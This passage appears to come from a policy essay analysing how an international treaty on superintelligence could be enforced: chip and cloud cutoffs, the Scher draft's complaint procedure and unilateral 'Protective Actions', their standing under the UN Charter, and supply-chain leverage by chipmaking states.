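If the organisation withdraws a country's certificate because one of that country's companies has trained a forbidden model, other members could cut the country off from several things. Some of these measures would take effect much faster than others.

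| What members cut off | How soon it hurts | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Hours | Renting through a company in another country |
| Foreign customers for its AI services | Days | Selling through a middleman |
| Parts and servicing for its chip factories | Weeks to months | Stockpiles and local engineers |
| New AI chips | Months to years | Smuggling, or making its own |

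None of these would switch off the chips the country already owns, so the company could go on training with them. A chip ban would gradually leave the country further behind its rivals, but it is too slow to stop a particular training run.

Cutting off cloud access can stop a training run if the run uses rented chips and the provider knows who the customer is. The second condition is hard to meet. Chinese companies have partly avoided American restrictions on chip sales by renting chips in data centres abroad. Certified states would therefore need to make cloud providers check who ultimately controls each large customer, much as banks are supposed to do.

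These measures would be hard to use against the United States, because its companies design most AI chips and run the largest cloud services. Certified states would have to give up these suppliers. If 40 of them refused, the organisation would have to withdraw 40 more certificates or admit that the rule didn't apply to large states. The threat works only while a state would be worse off without access to the certified states than without access to the offender.

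China depends more on foreign technology, but the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022, so a further ban would add less pressure. China has responded by building up its own chip industry. Banning Chinese exports would hurt China more, but as Chinese factories adopt AI, a strict ban would come to cover most of what they make, and few governments would accept the resulting shortages.

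### Complaints and Protective Actions

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues relies less on trade. Under its Article XI, any party can complain about another. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is inadequate, the complainant can take the matter to the Executive Council.

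If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Either founder, the United States or China, could probably block all of these measures in its own case. The listed penalties also don't include suspending a founder's vote. The timetable is fast by diplomatic standards, but it sets no deadline for the Council's ruling.

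Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions on its own, without waiting for the Security Council, if there is credible evidence that a state or company anywhere is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage of the project, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The target doesn't have to be a party to the agreement.

The draft limits Protective Actions to those that are necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for ending the action as soon as security permits. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. It should also avoid harming civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", a qualification that gives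 the attacker considerable discretion.

The Council reviews each action afterwards, but a founder that had carried out an unjustified bombing could presumably block a finding against itself. An action must also end when "the coalition" certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, but Article XII doesn't specify who certifies this. If the Council does, the founder carrying out the bombing could refuse to certify.

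Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling, and argue that being open about the use of force makes deterrence clearer and misuse harder. They also concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Other governments can at least hold an attacker to a written list of conditions, but the attacker can also use the list to justify, in legal terms, an attack it wanted to carry out anyway.

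### The Charter's rules on force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and states can defend themselves under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

Article XII of the draft invokes Article 51, but training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. The draft goes well beyond this by allowing action when somebody is about to start *developing* superintelligence, possibly years before the system could harm anyone. Scher and colleagues would answer that by the time a superintelligent system attacks, it is too late to defend against it. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but existing law doesn't clearly accept it. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the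 Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These show that powerful states take such measures, but their legality is disputed.

Under the draft, the parties would also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. A state can invite foreign forces onto its territory, so advance consent might make some actions lawful. But lawyers disagree about whether consent in an old treaty still counts once the government objects, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. States outside the agreement would not have consented at all.

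Cyprus is a discouraging example. In a 1960 treaty it accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act alone to restore its constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Turkish troops are still there, although the treaty allowed action only to restore the constitutional order.

The legal question may matter less if the offender is the United States or China, since bombing a data centre in either could start a nuclear war. Cyber sabotage is more plausible. The attacker could stop if the conflict began to escalate, and the victim could pretend not to have noticed. But a saboteur would want to keep its methods secret, so other governments would find it hard to judge whether the attack was justified.

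### Reciprocity or the supply chain

One view is that only the United States can enforce limits on China, and only China on the United States, because any other government would suffer more from a confrontation than either of them would. The two can also hurt each other quickly. In October 2025 China announced wider controls on rare earth exports, and within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend those controls and some American export restrictions for a year.

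Scher and colleagues describe ways to build this mutual pressure into the hardware, but don't include them in the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. Alternatively, new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running, so a state that left the agreement would soon be unable to use them. Unlike an export ban, these measures would affect chips the offender already owned. But each government would fear that the other might shut down computers its hospitals and banks rely on during an unrelated dispute, and the controls would be an obvious target for hackers.

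Reciprocity is risky with AI because the simplest way to answer a breach is to copy it. If China trained a forbidden model and the United States responded by training one too, the world would have two dangerous models. Punishments that only withhold something, such as chips or permission for declared training runs, are safer, but they may also fail. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, the United States stopped sharing data in return. Russia did not come back, and inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

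Other countries have a further reason to doubt this approach. Each superpower would watch for cheating by the other, but if both decided the limits were too strict, neither would object to the other's breach.

The United States and China don't control the whole chip supply chain, so the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could put pressure on both. The four wouldn't need a treaty vote, because each can refuse export licences under its own law. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. A halt to Taiwanese chips or Korean memory would hurt American AI companies within months.

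The Dutch case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Dutch government acted under American pressure. These countries would be acting alone against the United States. About 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 came from North American customers, ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. Any one of them would find it very hard to punish even a clear breach by cutting off American companies.

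The supplier countries might do better to set conditions in advance. Together, they could require every buyer of advanced chips, memory or chipmaking machines, in any country, to admit the safety body's inspectors. An American company would then be accepting a term of sale, and its government would have less reason to treat the rule as a hostile act. Washington might still retaliate. The suppliers' leverage also won't last indefinitely, since TSMC is building factories in Arizona and China is developing its own lithography machines.
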